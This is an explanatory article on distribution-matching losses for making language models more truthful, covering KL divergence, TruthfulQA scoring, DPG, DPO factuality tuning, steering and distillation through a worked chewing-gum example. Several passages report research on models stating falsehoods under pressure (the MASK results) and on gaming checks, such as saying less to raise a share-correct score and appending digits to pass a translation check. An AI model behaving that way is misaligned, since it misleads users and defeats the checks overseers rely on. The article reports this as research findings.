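# Distribution-matching losses for making language models more truthful

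## What it means to train a model towards a truthful distribution

A distribution-matching loss measures how far a language model's output probabilities are from another set of probabilities, called the target distribution, and training reduces this difference. To make a model more truthful, researchers use a target that favours true answers. They do this during fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that has already learned to write by predicting a large body of text.

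Human text contains misconceptions, and a model pre-trained to predict it well will reproduce them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called the results "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that are likely under the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that they tested answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show mathematically that minimising the usual pre-training loss is equivalent to matching the distribution of the data. A model that matched it perfectly would repeat a myth exactly as often as the data do. Distribution matching for truthfulness still trains the model to match a distribution, but replaces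 the data distribution with a more truthful one.

Distribution matching requires an explicit target distribution before training begins. Korbak, Dymetman and Elsahar (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, distinguish this from reward maximisation, in which an algorithm raises a score step by step and nobody has to specify the final probabilities. They also show that KL-control, a form of reward maximisation with a penalty for drifting from the original model, counts as distribution matching because it implies a target.

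### From one right answer to a full set of probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $y_{<t}$ stands for the prefix, the text already written when the model computes the probabilities for token $t$.

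Suppose someone asks a base model (the model before any truthfulness training) what happens to swallowed chewing gum, and only three replies are possible. The model gives 0.30 to "it passes through you", which is true, 0.60 to "it stays for seven years", which is a myth, and 0.10 to "I don't know". Both claims begin with "it", so that token has a probability of 0.90. The model's mistake is in predicting the next token, where it gives one third to "passes" and two thirds to "stays". The rest of each sentence follows with certainty, so the two claims have probabilities of 0.90 × 1/3 = 0.30 and 0.90 × 2/3 = 0.60.

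Ordinary supervised fine-tuning shows the model one correct answer and minimises the cross-entropy, $-\sum_v T(v)\log \pi(v)$, where $v$ runs over the alternatives, $T$ is the target and $\pi(v)$ is the model's probability for $v$. Here $T$ is a hard label, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for everything else. Only the correct answer's term remains, so the loss for the gum question, where the model gives that answer a probability of 0.30, is $-\log 0.30$, or about 1.20. A distribution-matching loss replaces the hard label with a soft label, a full set of probabilities over the alternatives.

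The difference shows in the direction of the training step. Models compute probabilities from raw scores called logits. For a loss of this kind, the gradient for each alternative's logit is the model's probability minus the target's (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*). Training raises the logit when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive. In the table, each reply is one alternative, and the soft label was chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

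| Reply | Base model | Hard label | Gradient | Soft label | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It passes through you" | 0.30 | 1 | −0.70 | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| "It stays for seven years" | 0.60 | 0 | +0.60 | 0.10 | +0.50 |
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Training on the hard label lowers the probability of "I don't know" along with that of the myth, and stops only when the true answer reaches a probability of 1. With the soft label, training stops when the true answer reaches 0.80, and the probability of "I don't know" doesn't change. This difference depends on having one label per question. If a dataset has a hundred answers to the same question and eighty are right, the hard labels together act as a soft label, because the model learns from their average.

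### KL divergence, teacher, student and prefix

The usual measure of distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)=\sum_{v} P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of $P$ and $Q$, which gives two different losses. The model being trained is called the student, and when another model supplies the target, that model is called the teacher. Forward KL is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{student})$ and weights each disagreement by the target's probability. Reverse KL is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{target})$ and weights it by the student's. For the base model and the soft label in the table, using natural logarithms, forward KL is 0.61, mainly because the student gives the true answer too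 little probability. Reverse KL is 0.78, mainly because the student gives the myth too much. When the student cannot match the target exactly, the two losses train it towards different distributions.

Fine-tuning on correct answers is a special case of distribution matching. Huang and colleagues write cross-entropy as forward KL plus the entropy of the target, which measures how spread out the target is. Training cannot change the target's entropy, so minimising cross-entropy also minimises forward KL. When the target is a single hard label, its entropy is zero and the two losses are equal.

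Language models generate answers token by token, so in practice the distributions are compared at each prefix. In the gum example, the base model and the soft label have the same distribution for the opening token, with a probability of 0.90 for "it". They differ at the prefix "it", where the forward KL is 0.673. Multiplying this by 0.90, the target's probability of reaching that prefix, gives 0.61, the same as the figure for whole answers. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) states the corresponding rule for reverse KL, where the sum runs over prefixes that the student generates. Computing each term over the full vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so many implementations keep only the most likely tokens. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses sixteen.

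Off-policy training takes its prefixes from a fixed source or from the teacher, while on-policy training takes them from the student's own outputs. Papers often pair forward KL with off-policy text and reverse KL with on-policy text, but Piskorz and colleagues treat the source of the prefixes and the direction of the KL as separate choices. The prefixes determine where the distributions are compared, and the KL direction determines how differences between them are weighted.

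### Truthfulness and three of its neighbours

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a truthful system as one whose every statement is true, whatever the system believes. Lin and colleagues instead count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I don't know" therefore passes, and a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful, so they also score informativeness. Under their truthfulness rule, the base model in the gum example is truthful with probability 0.40 rather than 0.30.

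Faithfulness is agreement with a text given to the model. If a user pastes in a leaflet that claims gum stays in the body for seven years, a summary that repeats the claim as fact is faithful to the leaflet but false.

About 60 in 100 of the answers that a calibrated model gives with a confidence of 0.60 are right, so a single question about gum can't show whether a model is calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) scores a model's accuracy separately from whether its stated confidence tracks correctness, since a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The 0.60 that an output distribution assigns to the seven-year answer may reflect how often people write that sentence rather than how likely it is to be true.

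The remaining property is honesty, which means saying what one internally represents as true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a man whose paranoia makes him believe in a bribe. He is honest when he reports this belief, even though it is false. A model can also state something false that it doesn't believe. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave 30 models prompts that pressed them to state something false, then asked each model about the same matter in neutral terms to establish what it consistently held to be true. None was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models of that period, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

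Honesty is also much harder to train for, because someone must first establish what the model internally represents as true. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, found a gap of 40 percentage points in LLaMA-7B, an early open model, between how well a classifier could pick out true answers from the model's internal activations and how often the model gave them. This suggests that the model represents some information about truth that its answers don't reflect. Where researchers cannot read a model's representations in this way, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined". Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a standard partly for this reason. Distribution-matching losses fit that preference, since researchers can compute them from output probabilities without establishing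 what the model believes. But training on these losses can make a model more truthful and less honest, for example when the target puts a probability of 0.80 on a true answer that the student internally represents as false.

### TruthfulQA and its scores

Most work on the subject reports results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues built to provoke imitative falsehoods. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues tested questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They added another 380 without that filter. Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) cites a TruthfulQA question about swallowing gum, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites one about watermelon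 seeds, for which "nothing happens" and "they pass through your digestive system" both count as true.

In MC1, as *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes it, the evaluator computes the model's probability for each of four or five options, one of which is true. The model gets the point if the true option has the highest probability. The base model in the gum example scores 0.

MC2 is the share of probability on the true answers, after the probabilities of all the reference answers are scaled to sum to 1. The gum model scores 0.40 if the reference list counts "I don't know" as true, and 0.33 if the list holds only the two claims about gum. A loss that moves probability from false reference answers to true ones raises MC2 directly, so MC2 is a sensitive measure of whether the training worked on those answers, but a weaker measure of anything else.

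Suppose training stops partway, leaving the gum model at 0.42 for the true answer, 0.48 for the myth and 0.10 for "I don't know". MC1 is still 0, while MC2 has risen from 0.40 to 0.52. Published MC2 figures also need care because definitions differ. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) defines MC2 as the proportion of questions on which the true answers together outweigh the false ones, so the same small shift takes the gum question from 0 to 1. *TRACESTEER* (2026) scores each answer in the standard way, by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens, which tends to give longer answers lower scores. An answer of ten tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of only 0.35.

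From the start, the benchmark's main task was free generation, in which the model writes an answer and a judge marks it for truthfulness and informativeness. Lin and colleagues did the judging themselves, then fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 that predicted their truthfulness verdicts with 90 to 96% accuracy. The best model they tested in 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. They had the model pick the most likely token at every step. Under that rule, the half-trained gum model still answers "it stays for seven years", even though its distribution has improved.

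Many evaluators now show the model all the options at once and ask it to choose. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) warned that a model could score well this way by picking the odd one out, and they now recommend a version with one true and one false option. TruthfulQA covers little beyond common misconceptions in any of these formats.

### The decisions in a training run

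The first decision in training a model this way is where the target probabilities come from. They can come from labelled answers, a truthfulness score, a stronger model, or the same model given a document that the student will not see. The next decisions are the direction of the divergence and the source of the prefixes. Training meant to add or correct facts must not damage the ones the model already had right. The target also sets how confident the model sounds, even if nobody chose that level deliberately. The last step is to test whether the model has become more truthful on questions the training did not cover.

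## Building the target from labelled answers or a truthfulness score

### A list of true answers

The simplest target distribution comes from a list of true answers to each question. Each of the $k$ answers on the list gets a probability of $1/k$, and every other text gets zero. With $T$ for this target and $\pi$ for the student, the forward KL is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T \,\|\, \pi)=-\log k-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

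Only the sum depends on the student, so minimising this loss amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on all the listed answers equally often.

Equal shares affect the model's wording. Suppose the list for the gum question contains "it passes through you" and "the gum transits the alimentary canal". The target gives each 0.5, although a base model would almost never write the second, so training teaches the model the list compiler's phrasing along with the fact. The shares also depend on how many wordings of each fact the list contains. If it has three wordings of "it passes through you" and one of "nothing happens", passing through gets 0.75, although nobody judged it three times as good an answer.

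A true answer missing from the list has a target probability of zero, just like the myth. Training therefore lowers the student's probability of giving that answer, and pushes harder when that probability is higher.

A checker that judges any answer can replace the list. Let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if the checker accepts answer $y$ to question $x$, and 0 otherwise. The target keeps the base model's probabilities $p_0$ for accepted answers, removes the rest, and rescales:

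$$p_c(y \mid x)=\frac{p_0(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}p_0(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)$$

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman proposed a target of this form in 2021, as Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) explain in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. If the checker accepts only "it passes through you" and "I don't know", their base probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25. Rescaling keeps the ratio between them, so natural wordings stay more likely than stilted ones, whereas a target built from a list of the two answers would make them equally likely.

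The distribution $p_c$ is also the closest to the base model among those that contain only accepted answers. For any such distribution $q$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0)$ equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_c)-\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $q$, the divergence from the base model is smallest when $q=p_c$. In the gum example, that minimum is $-\log 0.40$, or about 0.92. But the checker still either accepts or rejects each answer, so one wrong rejection removes a true answer from the target entirely.

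### Weighting the base model by a score

A graded score softens this. Let $r(x,y)$ be a truthfulness score for an answer, and let $b$ be a positive number that sets how strongly the score counts. The target is

$$p^*(y \mid x)=\frac{p_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/b\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities sum to 1. When two answers differ in score by $\Delta$, the target multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\Delta/b}$. A small $b$ therefore means a strong effect. With scores of only 0 and 1, $p^*$ approaches the checker's target as $b$ shrinks towards zero.

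KL-control, also called KL-regularised reinforcement learning, implies the same target. The derivation takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_0)
&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[r(x,y)-b\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right]\\
&=-b\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/b}}\right]\\
&=-b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p^*)+b\log Z(x)
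\end{aligned}$$

The last step substitutes $p_0\,e^{r/b} = Z\,p^*$, which follows from the definition of $p^*$. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the student, maximising the left-hand side is the same as minimising the reverse KL to $p^*$.

For the gum example, give the true answer a score of 1, the myth 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, and set $b=0.5$. (How much credit "I don't know" deserves is really a decision about how confident the model should sound.)

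| Reply | Base model | Score | Base × $e^{r/b}$ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It passes through you" | 0.30 | 1 | 2.217 | 0.718 |
| "It stays for seven years" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.194 |
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.272 | 0.088 |

The third column of numbers sums to $Z = 3.089$, and dividing by it gives the target. The objective on the left-hand side of the derivation is 0.35 for the untrained base model and 0.564 for the target. A model that always gave the true answer would get the full score of 1 minus a penalty of $0.5 \times 1.204$, which leaves 0.398. So the model that maximizes this objective still repeats the myth about one time in five. If that is too often, a smaller $b$ will reduce the rate.

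In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) treats this kind of fine-tuning as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior, the preferences as evidence, and $e^{r/b}$ as the likelihood. Korbak also argues that distribution matching is strictly more general than reinforcement learning of this kind.

### Where the base model has almost nothing

The Bayesian reading also makes a limit easy to see. Suppose the base model gives a true answer a probability of 0.001 and one false answer the remaining 0.999, with scores of 1 and 0. At $b=0.5$ the odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the target for the true answer is

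$$\frac{0.001\times 7.389}{0.001\times 7.389+0.999}\approx 0.007$$

A model that matched this target perfectly would still be wrong more than 99% of the time. The same scores and the same $b$ raised the probability of the gum answer from 0.30 to 0.718 because the base model already gave that answer a substantial probability.

Lowering $b$ raises the target probability of the rare true answer, which reaches 0.5 at a $b$ of about 0.145. But the same $b$ normally applies to every question, and at 0.145 a scoring error of 0.1 doubles an answer's odds, while at $b=0.5$ it raises them by 22%. A checker target puts all the probability on the true answer, however rare it was.

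Training is difficult when the true answer has a very low probability, because the methods below learn from answers that a model samples. With ten samples per question, a true answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in about one batch in a hundred. In the other batches, the score has no true answer to reward. Such answers have to come from outside the model, for instance from a stronger teacher or a document.

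### Fitting the target

A scorer can judge only complete answers, while a language model needs a probability for each next token. This means nobody can sample from $p^*$ directly, even though its value for any given answer is easy to compute up to the constant $Z(x)$. Distributional policy gradients (DPG), the algorithm that Khalifa and colleagues used, gets round this by sampling from the student and correcting for the difference. The gradient of the forward KL becomes

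$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters. Each sampled answer gets a weight equal to its target probability divided by the student's. At the start of training on the gum question, the weights are 2.39 for the true answer, 0.32 for the myth and 0.88 for "I don't know". They average 1 over the student's own samples. Implementations usually subtract that average, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes it less noisy. The weights become +1.39, −0.68 and −0.12, so training raises the true answer's probability and lowers the other two.

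The original algorithm fitted one distribution over texts, with a single constant $Z$. Questions are harder to handle because each has its own constant. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) estimates $Z(x)$ separately for each input. Its algorithm draws a batch of inputs, samples several outputs for each, averages $p_0\,c/\pi_\theta$ over those outputs to estimate $Z(x)$, then takes gradient steps with the corrected weights.

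Skipping this step and using one constant for all inputs scales each question's gradient in proportion to its $Z(x)$. For a checker target, $Z(x)$ is the probability that the base model's answer passes, so the questions that the model nearly always gets wrong would contribute least to training.

Korbak and colleagues tried the method on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with 5,000 articles for training and 5,000 for testing. The model was T5-small, a text-to-text model from Google. Their checker accepted a summary if it contained at least four named entities (such as people, places and organisations) and every one of them also appeared in the article. Without the minimum of four, a summary with no names would pass.

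After training, summaries contained more named entities, a larger share of them came from the article, and more of them matched those in the human-written summaries. Overall overlap with the human summaries also rose, although training never used them. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the original model had been mentioning too few correct names. When they kept $Z$ constant, the student began to move away from its target again after around 500 epochs. They also tried plain reinforcement learning with the checker's output as the reward and no penalty for distance from the original model. That model named many more entities, but they were often irrelevant or invented.

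In the same paper, training made a rare behaviour common. The checker required number words in an English sentence to appear as digits in the French translation. T5-small did this in only 0.6% of cases before training and 70% after. This doesn't solve the problem of the 0.001 fact, because a fact such as somebody's date of birth doesn't follow a general rule. Writing "2" for "two" is one rule that applies across thousands of sentences, so success on one sentence carries over to the next.

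Go and colleagues generalised the algorithm so that one target could be fitted under many divergences. Their method, f-DPG, covers the family of f-divergences. A convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ defines each member, and forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence all belong to it. The gradient has the same form for all of them:

$$\nabla_\theta D_f(\pi_\theta\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{p(y)}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

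Changing the divergence changes only the weight $f'$. Choosing $f(t)=-\log t$ recovers DPG, and $f(t)=t\log t$ with the target $p^*$ gives KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Reverse KL can't be used with the checker target, because it becomes infinite if the student gives any probability to an answer that the target sets to zero.

Go and colleagues' factual-summarisation experiment reused the T5-small model, the news articles and the four-entity rule, with summaries of up to 128 tokens and 2,000 epochs of training. Their training curves show more named entities consistent with the article and a better match with the human-written summaries. Jensen-Shannon divergence brought the student closer to the target than forward KL did. They give numbers for a simpler task, in which GPT-2 had to include a particular word such as "amazing" or "Wikileaks". Before training, the share of its texts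 containing the word ranged from 8 in a million to 1 in 1,000, depending on the word. After training, the average was 45% with forward KL and 66% with Jensen-Shannon.

These experiments are dated, with models of 60 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They also tested faithfulness rather than truthfulness, and only a limited form of it, since a summary that names the victim as the burglar passes the entity check.

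### Preference pairs as an indirect route to the same target

Most later work on truthfulness avoided sampling during training by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the same $p^*$. Solving the definition for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=b\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}+b\log Z(x)$$

DPO then assumes that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. In the difference between the two scores, the awkward term $b\log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the student in place of $p^*$ leaves a loss that needs nothing but pairs of answers and their probabilities:

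$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(b\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-b\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

In the gum example, the true answer and the myth differ in score by 1, so the assumed judge prefers the true answer in $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, of comparisons. If the data match that rate and the corresponding rates for comparisons with "I don't know", the loss is lowest at $p^*$.

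Truthfulness data seldom look like this, because an automatic scorer usually marks the true answer as the winner every time. The loss then has no minimum at $p^*$ or anywhere else. It keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, so how far the student moves depends on when training stops.

The loss also depends only on the two answers in the pair. Suppose that after training, the gum model gives the true answer probability 0.15, the myth 0.03 and "I don't know" 0.82. The loss for that pair is 0.275, lower than the 0.313 it would have at $p^*$, even though the probability of the true answer has halved.

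**Factuality tuning.** In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built such pairs without human labels for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, early open models from Meta. One task was to write short biographies of 355 well-known people, and the other was to answer six questions about each of 200 medical conditions. The researchers kept 59 of the people and 50 of the conditions for testing. They sampled ten answers per biography prompt and six per medical question, scored each answer, and took every pair with unequal scores as a preference, which gave up to 45 pairs per biography prompt.

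They compared two scores. The reference-based score uses FactScore, a procedure from earlier work in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 splits an answer into single claims and a smaller model checks each claim against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. For the certainty-based score, which uses no reference, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question and a base model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of those 20 answers that fall in the largest group of matching answers.

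The table gives the average number of facts per answer for Llama-2-7B, as counted by FactScore.

| Training | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Medical: correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 0.701 | 11.75 | 6.75 | 0.635 |
| DPO, Wikipedia-based score | 17.06 | 2.00 | 0.895 | 12.53 | 3.47 | 0.783 |
| DPO, certainty-based score | 11.31 | 2.06 | 0.846 | 11.41 | 4.80 | 0.704 |

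Both scores reduced errors, but only the Wikipedia-based score also increased the number of correct facts. Training also had unintended effects: answers became plainer, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated the Llama-1 model trained on Wikipedia-based scores less conversational than the supervised model on 77.5% of 40 questions.

*GRATH* (Chen, Song and Li, 2024) used no scorer. It gave a model science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark and asked it to write one correct and one incorrect answer to each. This produced 1,092 pairs, with each answer labelled according to which kind the model had been asked to write. After a round of DPO, the improved model rewrote the correct answers, and a second round used these with the original incorrect ones. Llama2-Chat-7B went from 30.23% to 54.71% on TruthfulQA's MC1 and from 45.32% to 69.10% on MC2.

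It's unclear how much of this gain is truthfulness. When Chen and colleagues ran DPO on ARC-Challenge's own human-labelled answers, which are presumably more reliable than those of a 7-billion-parameter model, MC1 reached only 36.72%. They attribute this to a gap between domains. GRATH's prompts included six example questions and answers from TruthfulQA, so the generated pairs resembled the test more closely than the labelled ones did. Using examples from another dataset instead reduced the gain. This suggests the model partly learned the style of TruthfulQA answers.

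The training also lowered the accuracy of Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, on the academic exam questions of the MMLU benchmark, from 60.70% to 51.39%. After many more rounds, MC2 sometimes became impossible to compute. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have drifted so far that it gave fluent text almost no probability. The formula for $p^*$ shows one way such drift can happen. GRATH uses the model from each round as the base model for the next. Even if each round matched its target exactly, two rounds with the same scores would lead to $p_0\exp(2r/b)$, which is the original target with $b$ cut in half.

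### Targets for averages, and targets that steering cannot reach

A requirement can also apply to the model's answers as a group. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, start from a statistic $h$ of each output and a desired average $h^*$, then look for the distribution closest to the base model that has that average. With no limit on the form of the distribution, the solution is

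$$p_\alpha(y)\propto p_0(y)\exp\!\big(\alpha^\top h(y)\big)$$

This is the same score-based target, except that the weights $\alpha$ are determined by the constraint rather than chosen in advance. For the gum question, a developer could require the model to give the true answer 80% of the time. Starting from a probability of 0.30, this requires $e^\alpha=9.33$, so $\alpha$ is about 2.23. In the earlier notation, with a score of 1 for the true answer and 0 for everything else, $b$ would be 0.45. A target rate is easier to discuss than a value of $b$, but a model could meet an average target over many questions and still be nearly always wrong on one topic.

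Smith and colleagues propose two losses for this. The first is the reverse KL to $p_\alpha$, with $\alpha$ estimated from samples of the base model. The second does not use $\alpha$ and adds the squared gap between actual and desired averages to a KL penalty. In simulations, the first loss was no longer well defined beyond 30 constraints because the estimate of $\alpha$ failed, while the second worked with up to 1,000. They apply the losses to protein design, image generation and language modelling, with models of up to nine billion parameters.

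The target is also useful without retraining the model. Steering changes a model's output by adding a vector to its internal activations as it generates text. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add one vector $u_t$ at each position $t$, just before the layer that produces the logits. They show that choosing these vectors to maximise the expected score minus a KL penalty projects $p^*$ onto the set of distributions the vectors can produce, which means finding the distribution in that set with the smallest reverse KL to $p^*$.

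That set generally doesn't contain $p^*$, because the correction that $p^*$ requires depends on the prefix, while the vector at a given position is the same for every prefix. In the gum example, the second token needs a push towards "passes" if the answer began with "it", but no push if the answer began with "I".

The KL penalty over whole answers takes a lot of compute to differentiate, because an early change alters every later prefix. Entesari and colleagues replace it with half the variance of the logit changes at each position, taken under the unsteered model. At the prefix "it", matching $p^*$ means raising the logit of "passes" by 2 relative to "stays". The approximate penalty is 0.444, and the exact KL is 0.433. The approximation is less accurate for larger logit changes. On preference and code-generation tasks, with four models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, the method produced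 the highest-scoring responses on average in six of seven settings. They did not test it on truthfulness, where the quality of the score matters more than the projection.

### When the scorer is wrong

A truthfulness score is a proxy, so $p^*$ raises the probability of answers that the scorer wrongly rates as true. The next table keeps the gum model and $b=0.5$ and changes only the scores, which are listed in the order true answer, myth, "I don't know".

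| Scores | "It passes through you" | "It stays for seven years" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Correct: 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.718 | 0.194 | 0.088 |
| Scorer accepts both claims: 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.320 | 0.640 | 0.039 |
| Model's own probabilities: 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.205 | 0.749 | 0.046 |

A scorer makes things worse just by failing to detect the myth, because the myth becomes more probable as "I don't know" becomes less probable. Matching the target more exactly would not help.

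The factor $p_0$ in the target protects against some scoring errors. In the translation experiment, plain reinforcement learning produced a model that appended all the digits to the end of each sentence, which passed the check but ruined the translation. The base model almost never writes like that, so a target built on $p_0$ gives such outputs very little probability. But $p_0$ does not protect against a scorer that accepts common misconceptions, because the base model already gives them high probability.

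When a score is based on the share of correct claims, the easiest way to raise it can be to say less. A biography with a single safe claim gets a perfect score, while one with 17 correct facts and 2 errors gets 0.89. With the certainty-based score, Tian and colleagues saw Llama-1's correct facts per biography fall from 13.78 to 10.59, while the share correct rose from 0.568 to 0.783.

They also had people check the facts by hand for the Llama-1 model trained on Wikipedia-based scores. On biographies, the share of correct facts was 0.921 by FactScore and 0.846 by the human count, but both measures showed a similar improvement from training, of 25 and 26 points respectively. On medical questions, the gain was 27 points by FactScore and only 18 by the human count, so about a third of the measured gain was a higher score without a matching increase in correct facts. The checkers used the same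 Wikipedia articles, so they could catch mistakes in extracting and matching claims but not errors in Wikipedia.

Scoring answers by the model's own certainty removes the need for a reference article, which is useful for niche subjects where good reference texts are hard to find. But the method depends on the model being right when it is certain. This seems to have held well enough for biographies of famous people, where errors fell by more than half. Results were mixed for medical questions, and with Llama-1 the number of incorrect facts per answer rose slightly, from 6.31 to 6.88.

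Another problem is that Tian and colleagues measured a claim's certainty by the share of answers in the largest group, even if the claim doesn't belong to that group. If 18 of 20 answers put the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace in Paris, a biography that puts it in Vienna still scores 0.9 on that claim. Counting only the answers that agree with the claim would fix this, but on the gum question it leads to the last row of the table, where training raises the myth from 0.60 to 0.75. Much of TruthfulQA consists of such questions. A reference can correct a shared misconception if it doesn't repeat it.

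## Copying the probabilities of a stronger model

In knowledge distillation, a larger or better-trained model (the teacher) can also supply the target distribution for the model being trained (the student). The teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, so the student can match it at each prefix, whereas a truthfulness score applies only to complete answers. The teacher may also give a high probability to true answers that the student almost never produces.

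### The distillation loss and its temperature

The standard loss comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. At each prefix, it combines the cross-entropy on the correct token $y^\star$ with the forward KL to a softened version of the teacher's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\lambda\log\pi(y^\star)+(1-\lambda)\,\tau^2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\tau\,\|\,\pi_\tau)$$

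Here $q$ is the teacher, $\pi$ is the student, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the label. The temperature $\tau$ controls the softening. Dividing a model's logits by $\tau$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling:

$$q_\tau(v)=\frac{q(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u q(u)^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose a teacher gives the three replies to the gum question probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A temperature of 2 replaces these with their square roots, 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316. Dividing each by their sum, 1.600, gives about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

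Softening makes small probabilities count for more. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network classifies an image of a handwritten 2 and gives the label "3" a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the label "7" a probability of $10^{-9}$. The difference shows that the image looks more like a 3 than a 7, but probabilities this small barely affect the loss. Softening with a temperature of 2 raises them to about $10^{-3}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$.

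The factor $\tau^2$ keeps the balance between teacher and label steady when the temperature changes. The student in the next table is the base model from the gum example.

| Reply | Teacher | Student | Gradient, τ = 1 | Teacher, τ = 2 | Student, τ = 2 | Gradient, τ = 2, times τ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It passes through you" | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.52 | 0.33 | −0.38 |
| "It stays for seven years" | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0.28 | 0.47 | +0.39 |
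| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Without the factor, the teacher term's gradient for the true answer would be only −0.09 at a temperature of 2. The label term's gradient for that answer would stay at −0.70, because that term always uses a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature would therefore cut the teacher's influence to about a quarter, even if $\lambda$ stayed the same.

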